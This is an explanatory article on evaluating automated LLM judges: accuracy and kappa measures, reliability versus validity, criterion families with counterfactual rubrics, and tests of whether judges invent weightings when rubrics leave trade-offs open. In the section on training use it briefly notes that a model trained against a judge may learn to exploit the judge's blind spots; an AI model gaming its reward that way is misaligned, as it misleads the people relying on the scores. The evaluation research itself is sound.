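# Testing whether automated judges of open-ended text follow their criteria, and what accuracy leaves out

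## What automated judges do and what their accuracy measures

An automated judge is a program that grades open-ended text, such as essays, summaries, medical advice, and chatbot replies, for which no complete list of correct answers exists. The program is now usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. An evaluator gives the model grading instructions and either one text or two competing texts, and the model returns a verdict. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge".

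The use of language models as judges spread because the alternatives are slow or crude. Expert graders are expensive and cannot keep up with the volume. A short script can mark a multiple-choice exam but not a discharge summary. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a text shares with a reference text. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that such metrics often miss factual consistency or the development of an argument. An evaluator can at least ask a language model to assess these qualities.

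The criterion is the standard that the evaluator gives the judge. It may be an answer key, a general principle ("prefer the more cautious advice") or a rubric, which is a written set of one or more items to check, sometimes with weights or a description of each score level. The usual checks on judges measure only how often they are right, but a judge can be right most of the time even if its verdicts don't depend on the criterion at all.

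### The formats

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) describes formats that evaluators still use. In pointwise grading, the judge sees one text and gives it a score or a pass/fail verdict. In pairwise grading, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In either format, the prompt can include a reference solution, which Zheng and colleagues used for mathematics problems because judges were accepting wrong answers.

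Pairwise grading of every pair of systems takes 45 comparisons per question for ten systems and 4,950 for a hundred. The verdict can also change with the order in which the prompt lists the two candidates, so careful evaluators run each comparison in both orders. Pointwise grading avoids both problems, but Zheng and colleagues warned that it may miss small differences and that absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes. The choice mostly depends on the use. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes that pairwise grading is central to collecting preferences, while pointwise grading suits tasks that need an absolute mark, such as giving partial credit for a student's solution.

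Rubrics can be used both to grade a single response and to compare two. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes AA-Briefcase, a test built from simulated business projects that uses both formats. For the rubric part, a judge receives one submission and one rubric item and must answer pass or fail. For the rest, a judge compares two submissions and picks the one with the deeper analysis or the more professional presentation.

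Some rubrics leave more to the judge's discretion than others. In the system that Hong and colleagues built, the judge marks each item on a checklist 0, 1 or 2 (absent, partly present, clearly present), and a fixed calculation turns the marks into a score. The judges in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each of these mattered for the subject, and then gave an overall verdict. The rubric didn't specify the weights, so the judges set part of the criterion themselves.

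A reward model is a different kind of grader. Developers train it on preferences, typically records of which of two replies people liked better, to give the preferred reply the higher score. It outputs a single number with no explanation, and many reward models have no input for stating a criterion.

### Where the verdicts go

Many benchmarks base their published scores on the verdicts of automated judges. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs one called HealthBench. Models reply in free text to 5,000 conversations, and GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, grades the replies against rubrics.

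People also use verdicts to choose a model for a job. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies of judges in medicine. In one, Wu and colleagues had several language models vote on which system to select for de-identification, the removal of identifying details from patients' records.

Automated judges have the most influence when they are used in training. In reinforcement learning, a judge can score a model's replies, and the training procedure then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Open Rubric System* (2026) gets its scores from a judge that compares replies criterion by criterion, under a rubric adapted to the differences between them. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) uses pointwise rubric verdicts as rewards. A grading error does more damage here than on a leaderboard because the model can learn to exploit it. Chen,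 Chen and colleagues (2026) make this point about preference training generally in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, arguing that the trained model may exploit whatever a judge cannot distinguish.

### Accuracy, agreement and correlation

Accuracy is the simplest measure. The evaluator collects items with known right answers and calculates the share the judge gets right. *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*, a self-published paper by the independent researcher Uyar, uses a version called base accuracy. This is the share of items on which the judge picks the correct one of two texts when applying the item's original criterion, with ties counted as wrong.

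Open-ended text seldom has a known right answer, so human labels usually stand in for one. Agreement is then the chance that a judge and a person give the same verdict on a randomly chosen item. It depends heavily on how ties are treated. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, the leading model of the time, agreed with human experts on 85% of votes where neither side declared a tie, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. When ties were included, and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers were counted as ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. (Random choice would give 50% without ties and 33% with them.) The human votes in that study expressed overall preference, so the 85% is evidence that GPT-4 could stand in for people's general preferences, but it is weak evidence about whether a judge would follow a more specific rubric.

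A judge's measured accuracy also depends on the reference it is compared with. In one study in the healthcare review, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts 51%.

Some agreement also comes for free. If 90% of texts deserve a pass, a judge that passes everything agrees with a correct grader 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

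Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement two graders would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of zero. Li and colleagues cite work by Yao and colleagues in which raw agreement was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on about half the items.

For numerical scores, many evaluators use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large misses more than small ones. It equals one minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to that expected by chance. The weight on a disagreement between scores i and j is (i − j)² / (U − L)², where U and L are the top and bottom of the scale. On a five-point scale, a one-point miss has weight 1/16 and a four-point miss has weight 1.

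Correlation is a looser measure than any of these. Rank correlation, for instance, measures whether the judge puts texts in the same order as people do. A judge that scores every essay one point higher than people do correlates perfectly with their scores, even though it never gives the same score.

### Why a high score does not show that the judge applies the criterion

When a judge scores high on one of these measures, evaluators tend to conclude that it is applying the criterion. According to Uyar, the usual validation relies on the unstated assumption that a judge which gets the original item right must be implementing the criterion in its prompt. The measures often have names that encourage this conclusion. For instance, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures "judgment validity" by accuracy, Cohen's kappa and a rank correlation, though it tests separately for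 several biases.

A judge that chooses between two texts with 80% accuracy beats the 50% expected from guessing, but it may not be using the criterion. Good texts are often good in several ways at once, so a judge that prefers good writing in general will often choose the text that a specific criterion favours.

Suppose an automated judge compares 100 pairs of patient leaflets under the criterion "prefer the more thorough leaflet". It ignores the criterion and picks the leaflet it rates higher overall, which is also the more thorough one in 80 of the pairs, so its accuracy is 80%. If the criterion is reversed to "prefer the less thorough leaflet" and the leaflets stay the same, the judge makes the same picks and its accuracy falls to 20%.

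| Pairs | Right under "more thorough" | Right under "less thorough" | Right under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 where the judge likes the more thorough leaflet | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 where the judge likes the less thorough leaflet | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| All 100 | 80% | 20% | 0% |

If general preference and the criterion favour the same text on a share a of the items, a judge that follows general preference and ignores the criterion scores a on the original items and 1 − a on the reversed ones. Whatever the value of a, the judge is right on exactly one version of each item, so its average accuracy across the two versions is 50%, and the share of items it gets right on both is zero.

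Correcting for chance agreement does not show whether a judge used its criterion. If the first leaflet is the right answer in half the pairs, and the judge picks the first leaflet half the time, the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 0.5. A judge with 80% accuracy then has a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. Ten healthcare studies in the review by Li and colleagues reported kappas from 0.59 to 0.88, which the review describes as broadly "moderate" to "strong". A judge could therefore score near the bottom of that range without using its criterion.

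Real judges probably follow the criterion on some items and their general taste on others. Suppose a judge follows the criterion on a share r of items, spread evenly over the test, and its taste on the rest. If its taste again agrees with the criterion on 80% of the original items, its accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2r on those items and 0.2 + 0.8r on the reversed ones, and it judges both versions correctly for a share r of items. At r = 0.5, the judge follows the criterion on only half the items, yet it scores 90% on the original test, which most people would consider very good. It scores 60% on the reversed test.

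For a fixed criterion and a steady supply of similar texts, accuracy on a representative sample estimates how often a judge will be right, even if the judge follows a general preference instead of the criterion. But the estimate then depends on how often the preference and the criterion agree, which varies between collections of texts. Agreement can fall when the texts come from a new model, and it may fall fastest in training, where the model is rewarded for texts the judge scores highly. People also use rubrics largely to ask for different things on different occasions, which they can't do with a judge that returns the same verdict under every rubric.

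The 80% overlap is an assumption, chosen to keep the numbers round. Chen and colleagues measured a cruder kind of overlap. They built predictors that use only the surface form of two texts and compared their predictions with five public sets of labels. The predictors reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes from MT-bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues introduced. A language model's general taste presumably depends on much more than surface form, so its overlap with a typical criterion could well be higher, but these figures do not show by how much.

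### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory, which developed in psychology and education, distinguishes reliability from validity. A reliable judge gives the same verdict when it repeats a measurement, and a valid judge measures what it is supposed to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links random error, which makes repeated measurements inconsistent, to problems of reliability, and systematic error to problems of validity.

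The leaflet judge is perfectly reliable in the sense that it would pick the same leaflets in each of a thousand runs. Chen and colleagues compare such an instrument to a thermometer stuck at one reading, which stays the same under any disturbance but doesn't measure the temperature. Zheng and colleagues encountered a milder version of this problem in 2023. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the share of cases in which GPT-4's verdict stayed consistent after the candidates swapped places from 65.0% to 77.5%, but they cautioned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

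The distinction matters in practice because the standard way to reduce random error, a majority vote among several judges, does not reduce systematic error. If three judges are each right on 80% of items and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right on 89.6%. If they all share the same general taste and ignore the criterion in the same way, the vote is still right on only 80%, and their unanimity makes the result look more reliable than it is.

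*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a real case of shared error in a study of language models working in teams. The study was meant to count the falsehoods that a model asserts, but its judge counted any statement incompatible with the facts, including those in which a model was only reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges reproduced the error when scored in the same way. A better judge answering the same question would not have fixed this, because the question did not match what the study was meant to measure.

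Repeating a prompt is enough to test reliability, but testing validity takes more work. Feuer and colleagues check statistically how well a judge's scores on the separate criteria account for its overall verdict. A poor fit suggests that something outside the rubric is affecting the verdict, or that the judge combines its scores in a way the analysis cannot capture. A good fit is weaker evidence of validity than it seems, because one general impression could influence every score.

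A more direct test is to change something that should alter the verdict and check whether it does. Chen and colleagues edit the text under a fixed criterion, for example by deleting a hedge so that a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Uyar instead edits the criterion and leaves the texts unchanged, using matched sets of items called criterion families.

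## Building test items in which only the criterion changes

Each criterion family in Uyar's study has four members, and the judge sees the same task and the same two candidate texts in all of them. One member uses the base criterion, two use rewordings of it, and one uses a counterfactual criterion under which the other text should win. A judge that applies its criterion will pick the same text under the base criterion and both rewordings, and the other text under the counterfactual.

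Building a family takes six steps. Suppose the task is to choose between two leaflets about asthma inhalers.

1. Fix the task and both texts. One leaflet covers dosage, side effects and storage, and the other covers only dosage. Nobody edits either leaflet after this point, so a change in the verdict can't come from the texts.
2. Write the base criterion ("prefer the leaflet that covers more topics") and record the winner.
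3. Write two rewordings that keep its meaning. Uyar used one that changes the vocabulary and one that changes the structure. "Pick the leaflet that deals with the larger number of subjects" is safe. "Pick the longer leaflet" isn't, because a long leaflet can stick to one topic.
4. Write the counterfactual criterion, here "prefer the leaflet that covers fewer topics".
5. Check that the same leaflet wins under the base criterion and both rewordings, and that the other one wins under the counterfactual. Discard the family if this fails.
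6. Freeze the set before running any judge on it. An evaluator who can still remove families after reading the verdicts may end up removing the ones on which a favoured judge does badly, even without meaning to.

The rewordings act as a control, because a judge whose verdict flips after any edit to the prompt would otherwise look responsive to the criterion. The counterfactual detects judges that ignore the criterion, which would pass every other check. Uyar also presents each member with the candidates in both orders, so a family takes eight prompts and a test of 600 families takes 4,800.

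### Earlier tests of the same kind

Both kinds of check are older than automated judges. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted them from software engineering, where testers often examine a program only through its inputs and outputs. Its method, CheckList, includes invariance tests, in which an edit shouldn't change the output, and directional tests, in which an edit should move the output in a known direction. For example, swapping one place name for another in a tweet about an airline shouldn't change the tweet's sentiment score, and adding "You are lame." shouldn't make the score more positive. The tester only needs to know how the two scores should relate, not the right score for either version of the tweet. Google's commercial sentiment model failed 20.8% of the place-name tests and 34.6% of the tests that added a negative phrase.

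Contrast sets resemble this design even more closely. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to test items from ten datasets. Most of the edits changed the correct answer, and models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals. A model passes a contrast set only if it answers every member correctly, the same rule Uyar applies to families in group criterion fidelity.

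Most of these edits change the text that the model has to classify. In one dataset, however, the task is to decide whether a statement supports or opposes a claim, and an expert changed the claim instead. The statement was that school uniforms emphasise socio-economic divisions. When the expert changed the claim from "uniforms should be worn" to "uniforms should be banned", the correct label changed from "against" to "for". This is nearly a counterfactual criterion, since the claim is the standard against which the unchanged statement is assessed.

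Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can reveal a failure but can't confirm a success, because no set covers every nearby input. Criterion families have the same limit. A judge that correctly changes its verdict when the criterion changes from "more topics" to "fewer topics" may still ignore a criterion about tone.

### Uyar's two designs

Uyar built both of his collections from Wikidata, the database of structured facts that accompanies Wikipedia.

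QA-Key consists of short factual questions about six relations. Four concern when and where a person was born or died, and the other two concern capitals and currencies. The criterion is an official answer key. One candidate matches the key and the other doesn't. For the counterfactual, Uyar replaces the key with an answer from another item that has the same relation and the same broad type of answer, so one currency replaces another. The candidate that was wrong now matches the key.

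BioRubric consists of pairs of two-sentence biographies of the same person. Both biographies give the same occupation, and they differ only in one additional fact, which is of the same kind in both, such as a notable work, an award or a field of work. The criterion is a rubric with explicit weights. The base version gives more weight to one of the two differing facts, and the counterfactual gives more weight to the other.

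The table shows one family from each collection, with Uyar's candidates and winners. The wording of the criteria and the number of points are illustrative.

| | QA-Key: "What currency is used in Sao Tome and Principe?" | BioRubric: Loretta Graziano Breuning |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | The Sao Tome and Principe dobra | Her occupation, and that she worked in happiness |
| Candidate 2 | The Eastern Caribbean dollar | The same occupation, and that she worked in management |
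| Base criterion | "The official answer is the dobra." Candidate 1 wins. | "Occupation 2 points, happiness 3, management 1." Candidate 1 wins, 5 to 3. |
| Rewording (vocabulary) | "The approved response is the dobra." Candidate 1 wins. | "Occupation earns 2 marks, happiness 3, management 1." Candidate 1 wins. |
| Rewording (structure) | "Dobra: this is what the answer key gives." Candidate 1 wins. | "Give 3 points for happiness, 1 for management and 2 for occupation." Candidate 1 wins. |
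| Counterfactual criterion | "The official answer is the Eastern Caribbean dollar." Candidate 2 wins. | "Occupation 2 points, happiness 1, management 3." Candidate 2 wins, 5 to 3. |

Uyar's procedure produced 6,168 valid families for QA-Key and 4,385 for BioRubric, the latter from 55,854 facts about 5,081 people. He cut each collection to 3,000 families and split it into fixed sets of 2,000 for training, 400 for development and 600 for testing.

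BioRubric is designed to rule out one explanation for failures on QA-Key, that the judge relies on its knowledge of the world when the key contradicts it. Sao Tome and Principe uses the dobra, so a judge that keeps choosing the dobra after the key changes may be unable to follow a key, or it may be able to but favor the true answer. Some users would even want a judge to resist a false key.

BioRubric has no such conflict, because both biographies are true whatever the weights. A judge therefore can't justify a wrong verdict by saying that the text it rejected is false. Uyar found a much larger gap between base accuracy and group criterion fidelity on BioRubric than on QA-Key, so a conflict with known facts can't account for most of the BioRubric gap.

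A judge may still favor one of two true candidates. "True" here means that Wikidata records the fact, and a language model may have seen one fact thousands of times in training and the other never. It could treat the unfamiliar one as an error, or rate the better-known award as more impressive. The design prevents the criterion from conflicting with the facts, but it doesn't remove every preference a judge might have, because the test is partly meant to detect those preferences.

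### Choices in the construction

Uyar's labels come from a database and simple arithmetic, so they are exact and easy to produce. But the test items are artificial. Few people need an automated judge for templated two-sentence biographies, and Uyar lists the distance from real evaluation pipelines among his study's limits. An alternative is to collect realistic pairs and ask people about one criterion at a time, as Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) did in *Multi-Crit* for answers to questions about images. Where people prefer one answer for its logic and the other for its brevity, changing the criterion changes which answer should win, and nobody has to invent a strange criterion. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), which built pairs whose winner depends on an added context to train reward models, also called for more data of this kind, preferably from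 human sources.

The evaluator also has to decide how close the two candidates should be. QA-Key pairs are clear-cut, because one answer matches the key and the other doesn't. Missing such an item is a clear fault in a judge, but passing it is weak evidence that the judge can handle harder cases. BioRubric pairs are close, since both texts earn points and only the weights separate them. Synthetic labels stay certain however similar the biographies look, because 5 points still beat 3. With human labels, people disagree more about the winner as the texts get closer, so a "wrong" verdict is weaker evidence that the judge made a mistake.

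#### Negating a rubric or reweighting it

A counterfactual rubric can ask for the opposite of the original or keep the same items and change their weights. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried the first approach on HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose rubrics come from clinicians. They sampled 1,000 conversations, used a small language model, Mistral-7B, to write a reversed version of a rubric, and checked the results by hand. The judge graded the same reply to the same conversation under each version.

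It is easy to negate a rubric item incorrectly. Suppose an item requires the reply to "recommend a thiazide diuretic", a common blood-pressure drug. A writer asked to reverse it might produce "advise against a thiazide diuretic". A reply that never mentions thiazides fails both items, so a judge that fails it twice has made no mistake. The correct negation is "does not recommend a thiazide diuretic", because every reply that fails the original item satisfies this one, so the correct verdict always changes.

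Some of the reversed items used by Bagaria and colleagues may have been opposites rather than strict complements. For replies written by Gemma, the judge gave the same verdict on both versions of 832 of the 1,000 items, and for 824 of these the verdict was "fail". Reversed items that were only opposites would produce this pattern, but so would a judge that fails almost everything. The counts can't separate these explanations, though the manual check makes it less likely that faulty reversals account for the whole pattern. In a related experiment that reversed the reply instead of the rubric, Bagaria and colleagues acknowledged that ambiguous rubrics and construction errors may have contributed to the results.

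Negating a criterion also changes its vocabulary. Bagaria and colleagues found that the word "not" appeared substantially more often in rubric items the judge failed than in those it passed. If the judge associates negative wording with failure, a negated item may push it towards "fail" whatever the reply contains. The evaluator would then be measuring the judge's reaction to the wording as well as to the meaning.

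Reweighting avoids both problems because the wording stays almost the same and only the weights change. But it can't reverse the verdict when one candidate is at least as good as the other on every item and better on one, because that candidate wins under any set of positive weights. Reweighted families therefore need pairs in which each candidate is better on some item. BioRubric's pairs meet this requirement by design, since each biography contains a fact that the other lacks.

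*MetaRubric* (2026), a paper on rubrics for reinforcement learning, uses a stricter procedure for machine-written counterfactuals. The prompt instructs a model to change exactly one relevant fact in the task, copy every unaffected rubric item word for word, and label each item as unchanged, changed in target, changed in weight, newly applicable, or no longer applicable. Because the task changes along with the rubric, the result isn't a criterion family in Uyar's sense. These labels would be useful for criterion families too, since a reviewer could see at once which edit is supposed to reverse the winner.

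#### Who certifies the reversal

A person or a model has to confirm that the winner really changes. The judge under test is the worst choice, because it passes by construction if the evaluator keeps only the families on which its verdict reverses. Another model is a better choice but still questionable. Gardner and colleagues observed that automated methods for editing an item just enough to change its correct answer mostly require a model that can already do the task. They advised experts to write such edits without seeing any model's outputs, because an editor who sees where a model fails starts to write items around that model's quirks.

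A short program can check synthetic items by adding up the points under each criterion and comparing the totals. People have to check realistic texts, ideally more than one person per item and without knowing which version is the counterfactual. A hand check of machine-written rubrics, as in Bagaria and colleagues, falls between the two. It catches a reversal that is plainly wrong but may miss one like the thiazide example, where the new item reads like a proper opposite and fails only for replies that don't mention the drug.

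### Rubrics that determine no winner

Adding up the points works only if the rubric fixes what each item is worth. Many rubrics don't. They list several qualities and leave open how much of one makes up for a lack of another. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, illustrate the problem with two answers to the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and comments on the cost. Answer B gives one short recommendation. The rubric has four pass/fail criteria, and Pan and colleagues consider two ways of weighting them:

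| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Score of A against B | | | 0.70 to 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.70 |

The rubric permits both weightings. A wins comfortably under one, and B wins by the same margin under the other. A judge that names either winner has added a premise about what matters more. When the judge doesn't state that premise, Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion". The term describes only the judge's output, not what happens inside the model.

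Their test for whether a rubric determines a winner goes as follows. For each criterion k, let x_k be +1 if A does better on it, −1 if B does better, and 0 if they are equal. Let w_k be the weight of the criterion, where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. A's advantage over B is then

u(w) = Σ w_k x_k

The evaluator finds the lowest and highest values of u over all the weightings that the rubric permits, instead of computing u for just one. A wins if the lowest value is above zero, and B wins if the highest is below zero. Otherwise the rubric does not determine a winner. In the travel example, u ranges from −0.40 to +0.40, so neither answer wins. When the limits on the weights are linear, such as "no criterion may count for more than 40%", finding the lowest and highest values is a routine optimisation problem.

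Any further limit on the weights can only narrow the interval or leave it unchanged, so it can produce a winner where there was none but can't overturn one the rubric already determined. This makes it safe to repair an undecided rubric by stating more about the weights.

When a rubric gives no weights, the minimal assumption is that every criterion has some weight. On that assumption alone, a candidate wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, which economists call Pareto dominance. If each candidate is better on some criterion, the pair remains undecided.

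#### TradeoffBench

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether judges respect this limit. It uses simple tasks, such as adding, comparing two numbers and converting units, so that a program can verify every property of every answer. The five criteria are correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the presence of a required word. In one item, the question is whether 66 or 11 is larger. Both answers are correct, well formatted and contain the required word. Only answer A includes both required supporting facts, and only answer B stays within nine words, so A is better on completeness and B on brevity.

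The set contains 4,200 pairs of answers from 700 tasks. One answer dominates in 2,566 pairs, the answers are equal on all five criteria in 289, and the criteria conflict in 1,345. The prompt gives the judge the full rule: name a winner if one answer dominates, return "equal" if the answers are equal on all five criteria, and return "underdetermined" if the criteria conflict. It also forbids the judge to infer weights or priorities or to count which answer wins on more criteria.

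In the main experiment, each judge saw a list of five entries instead of the answers themselves. Each entry stated which answer was better on one criterion, or that they were the same. This tested whether the judges could apply the rule, without also testing their reading comprehension. Six open-weight models gave their verdicts without first reasoning at length. All six were right on every dominance pair and every equality, but on the conflicts they named a winner that the rule didn't support in 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B) of cases.

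The perfect scores on the other pairs matter here. They show that the judges could read the list and produce the right label when the criteria agreed. Conflicts were where the rule broke down. Pan and colleagues then swapped the labels of the two answers and looked for cases in which a judge named the same answer as winner both times. There were 577 of these across the six models, and in all 577 the judge had picked the answer that won on more criteria, which is the counting rule the prompt had forbidden. (Many of the other unsupported verdicts depended on which answer carried the label A.)

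Extended reasoning nearly eliminated the problem. Pan and colleagues ran three models with reasoning enabled on every possible combination of five entries, in three notations. The models broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments of conflicts and got all 3,402 control judgments right. These results aren't directly comparable with the 9% to 81%, because the items, the sampling settings and some of the models differed. A fairer comparison is with the same three models on the same combinations with reasoning turned off. In total, they chose unsupported winners in 2,075 of 9,720 judgments, or 21%.

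The six original models did worse when they had to read the raw texts themselves under the same rule. Without reasoning, they picked the right answer on only 45% to 75% of the dominance pairs, so their errors on conflicts could no longer be traced to one cause. With reasoning and the explicit rule, Qwen3-8B named an unsupported winner in 84 of 400 presentations of a conflict, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 31. GPT-6.1-sol, the only frontier model in the study, made no such error.

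That result depended on the prompt stating the rule. When Pan and colleagues asked GPT-6.1-sol for an overall assessment and left the trade-offs open, it named a winner in 176 of the 400 presentations, even though its own criterion-by-criterion report showed a conflict every time. In 119 cases (29.8% of the 400), it stated no premise that would justify the choice. It named a winner in 5% of presentations when each answer led on one criterion and in 96% when the split was four to one. This indicates that when a rubric leaves trade-offs open, the model tends to pick the answer that leads on more criteria, often without reporting that it did so. It wasn't disobeying the prompt, which allowed an overall judgment. The prompt format changed along with the rule, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

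Most rubrics used in practice resemble the open version. The six smaller judges named a winner on 97% to 100% of a subset of 849 conflicts when an ordinary prompt asked which answer was better overall and allowed a tie.

#### Disagreement about the items themselves

A stated rule doesn't help if people disagree about whether a text meets each criterion. Pan and colleagues examined this with MultiPref, a collection in which four people compare the same two replies on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also give an overall preference. When they applied the dominance rule to each person's marks on the three criteria, the result disagreed with that person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average of the other three raters' marks instead, disagreement rose to 28.8%. The rule and the target preference were the same in both calculations, so the difference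 came from whose marks they used.

The same difficulty arises with language models. On 23 MultiPref pairs in which all four raters saw the same conflict, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations despite the explicit rule. In all 16, the model's own marks contained no conflict, and the verdict followed correctly from them. An evaluator who looked only at the verdicts would record a failure to follow the rule, when in fact the model's marks differed from the raters' judgments of the replies.

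Criterion families are easier to certify when they test for features nobody can dispute, such as whether a two-sentence biography mentions management. People can disagree about whether a reply is helpful, so a family built on helpfulness needs several people to mark each text before anyone can certify that the winner reverses when the criterion changes.

### When the verdict should reverse

A correct judge has to reverse its verdict only if the base criterion determines one winner and the counterfactual determines the other. In the notation above, u must be above zero for every weighting the base rubric permits and below zero for every weighting the counterfactual permits, or vice versa. If either interval contains zero, a correct judge need not reverse its verdict.

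BioRubric meets this condition easily. The shared occupation cancels out, so the first biography's advantage is the weight on happiness minus the weight on management. The rubric wouldn't need numbers, because "Happiness counts for more than management" is enough to determine the winner, and swapping "happiness" and "management" reverses the result.

With more criteria, an instruction that seems to determine the winner may not. Suppose an evaluator adds to the travel rubric that naming two options is the most important criterion, and expects answer A to win. Weights of 0.31, 0.11, 0.29 and 0.29 are consistent with that instruction, but they make B win by 0.58 to 0.42, so a judge can choose B and still follow the rubric. The evaluator could fix the item by stating that naming two options and mentioning the cost together count for more than half of the total weight. A then wins under every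 permitted weighting. In the counterfactual version, the other two criteria together count for more than half, and B wins under every permitted weighting.

Vague changes of emphasis are especially risky when a judge tends to count criteria. Suppose answer A is better on three criteria and answer B on two, and the counterfactual only adds an instruction to "pay more attention" to B's two. A judge that counts will still choose A, and the evaluator would score this as underreaction. But the test item is at fault, because the new wording never determined that B should win.

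Negated rubrics need the same check. If every item is pass/fail and the evaluator replaces each with its strict complement while keeping the weights, every x_k changes sign, which reverses any winner the original rubric determined. Negating only one of several items may not reverse the winner, because the remaining items may still give the original winner the higher total.

Uyar's scoring counts ties as wrong, so a judge that correctly declines to name a winner in an undecided family fails the item, while one that guesses may pass. The evaluator should either remove such families before freezing the set or keep them in a separate group, where judges may answer "underdetermined" and only that verdict is correct.

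## Scoring responsiveness and stability separately

A criterion family produces four verdicts, and Uyar combines them into five measures. For each family f in a set of N families, let b_f be 1 if the judge picks the right text under the base criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Let r_f be 1 if the judge is right under both rewordings, and let c_f be 1 if it is right under the counterfactual criterion. Then:

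- Base accuracy = Σ b_f / N
- Group criterion fidelity = Σ b_f r_f c_f / N
- Fidelity gap = base accuracy − group criterion fidelity
- Criterion sensitivity = Σ b_f c_f / Σ b_f
- Criterion invariance = Σ b_f r_f / Σ b_f

Sensitivity and invariance count only the families in which the judge got the base item right. Underreaction is one minus sensitivity, and overreaction is one minus invariance.

Here are invented results for ten families:

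| Families | Base | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | right | right | right | right |
| 5 and 6 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 7 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 8 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 9 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| 10 | wrong | right | right | right |

The judge is right on eight of the ten base items, so base accuracy is 0.8. Only families 1 to 4 have every verdict correct, so group criterion fidelity is 0.4 and the gap between the two is also 0.4. Of the eight families with a correct base verdict, five also have a correct counterfactual verdict (1 to 4 and 7), so sensitivity is 0.625. Six of the eight have correct verdicts on both rewordings (1 to 6), so invariance is 0.75. Counting each verdict separately, regardless of family, gives 31 correct out of 40, or 77.5%.

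Sensitivity excludes families 9 and 10, although the judge makes the same error there as in families 5 and 6. With only two candidates, a judge that is wrong on the base item and right on the counterfactual has picked the same text both times. The judge fails to change its pick in five of the ten families, but the underreaction rate is only three of eight.

Sensitivity and invariance also have different chance levels. A judge that tosses a coin for every verdict has an expected sensitivity of 0.5 but an expected invariance of 0.25, because invariance requires it to be right on two rewordings. Uyar tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On BioRubric, the biography collection, Llama had an invariance of 0.775, far above chance, and a sensitivity of 0.429, somewhat below chance.

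### Problems with the group score

Group criterion fidelity can't exceed base accuracy, because the verdict on the base item is one of the four that must be right. Some gap between the two measures is therefore built in, and it appears whenever a judge gets the base item right but another member of the group wrong, for whatever reason.

On BioRubric, Qwen had a base accuracy of 0.783 and a group criterion fidelity of 0.498, a gap of 0.285. A judge that was right on 78.3% of every kind of member, with independent errors, would get whole families right 0.783⁴ of the time, or about 0.38, and its gap would be about 0.41. Independent errors alone would therefore produce a larger gap than Qwen's, so the gap by itself is poor evidence that Qwen neglected its criterion.

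The separate rates are more informative. The judge with scattered errors would have a sensitivity of 0.783 and an invariance of 0.783², or about 0.61. Qwen's figures were 0.740 and 0.896, so it was a little less responsive than this benchmark and much steadier. For Llama, whose base accuracy was 0.727, the same benchmark predicts a sensitivity of 0.727, and the actual 0.429 is far below it. The case that a judge failed to follow a changed criterion is therefore much stronger for Llama than for Qwen. (The benchmark assumes that all four members are equally hard, which Uyar's published rates can't confirm.)

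Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, worked out a similar benchmark for contrast sets made of pairs. Suppose a model gets a answers right out of 2n, spread at random over n pairs. The probability that exactly c pairs are right on both members is

P(c | a) = C(n, c) · C(n − c, a − 2c) · 2^(a − 2c) / C(2n, a)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c things from n. Their "relative consistency" is the probability that such a model gets no more whole pairs right than the real one did. With 100 pairs, a model that has 65% of answers and 45% of pairs right scores 93%, while a model with 75% and 55% scores only 37%. The second model is better at the task, but it gets slightly fewer whole pairs right than its accuracy would lead one to expect.

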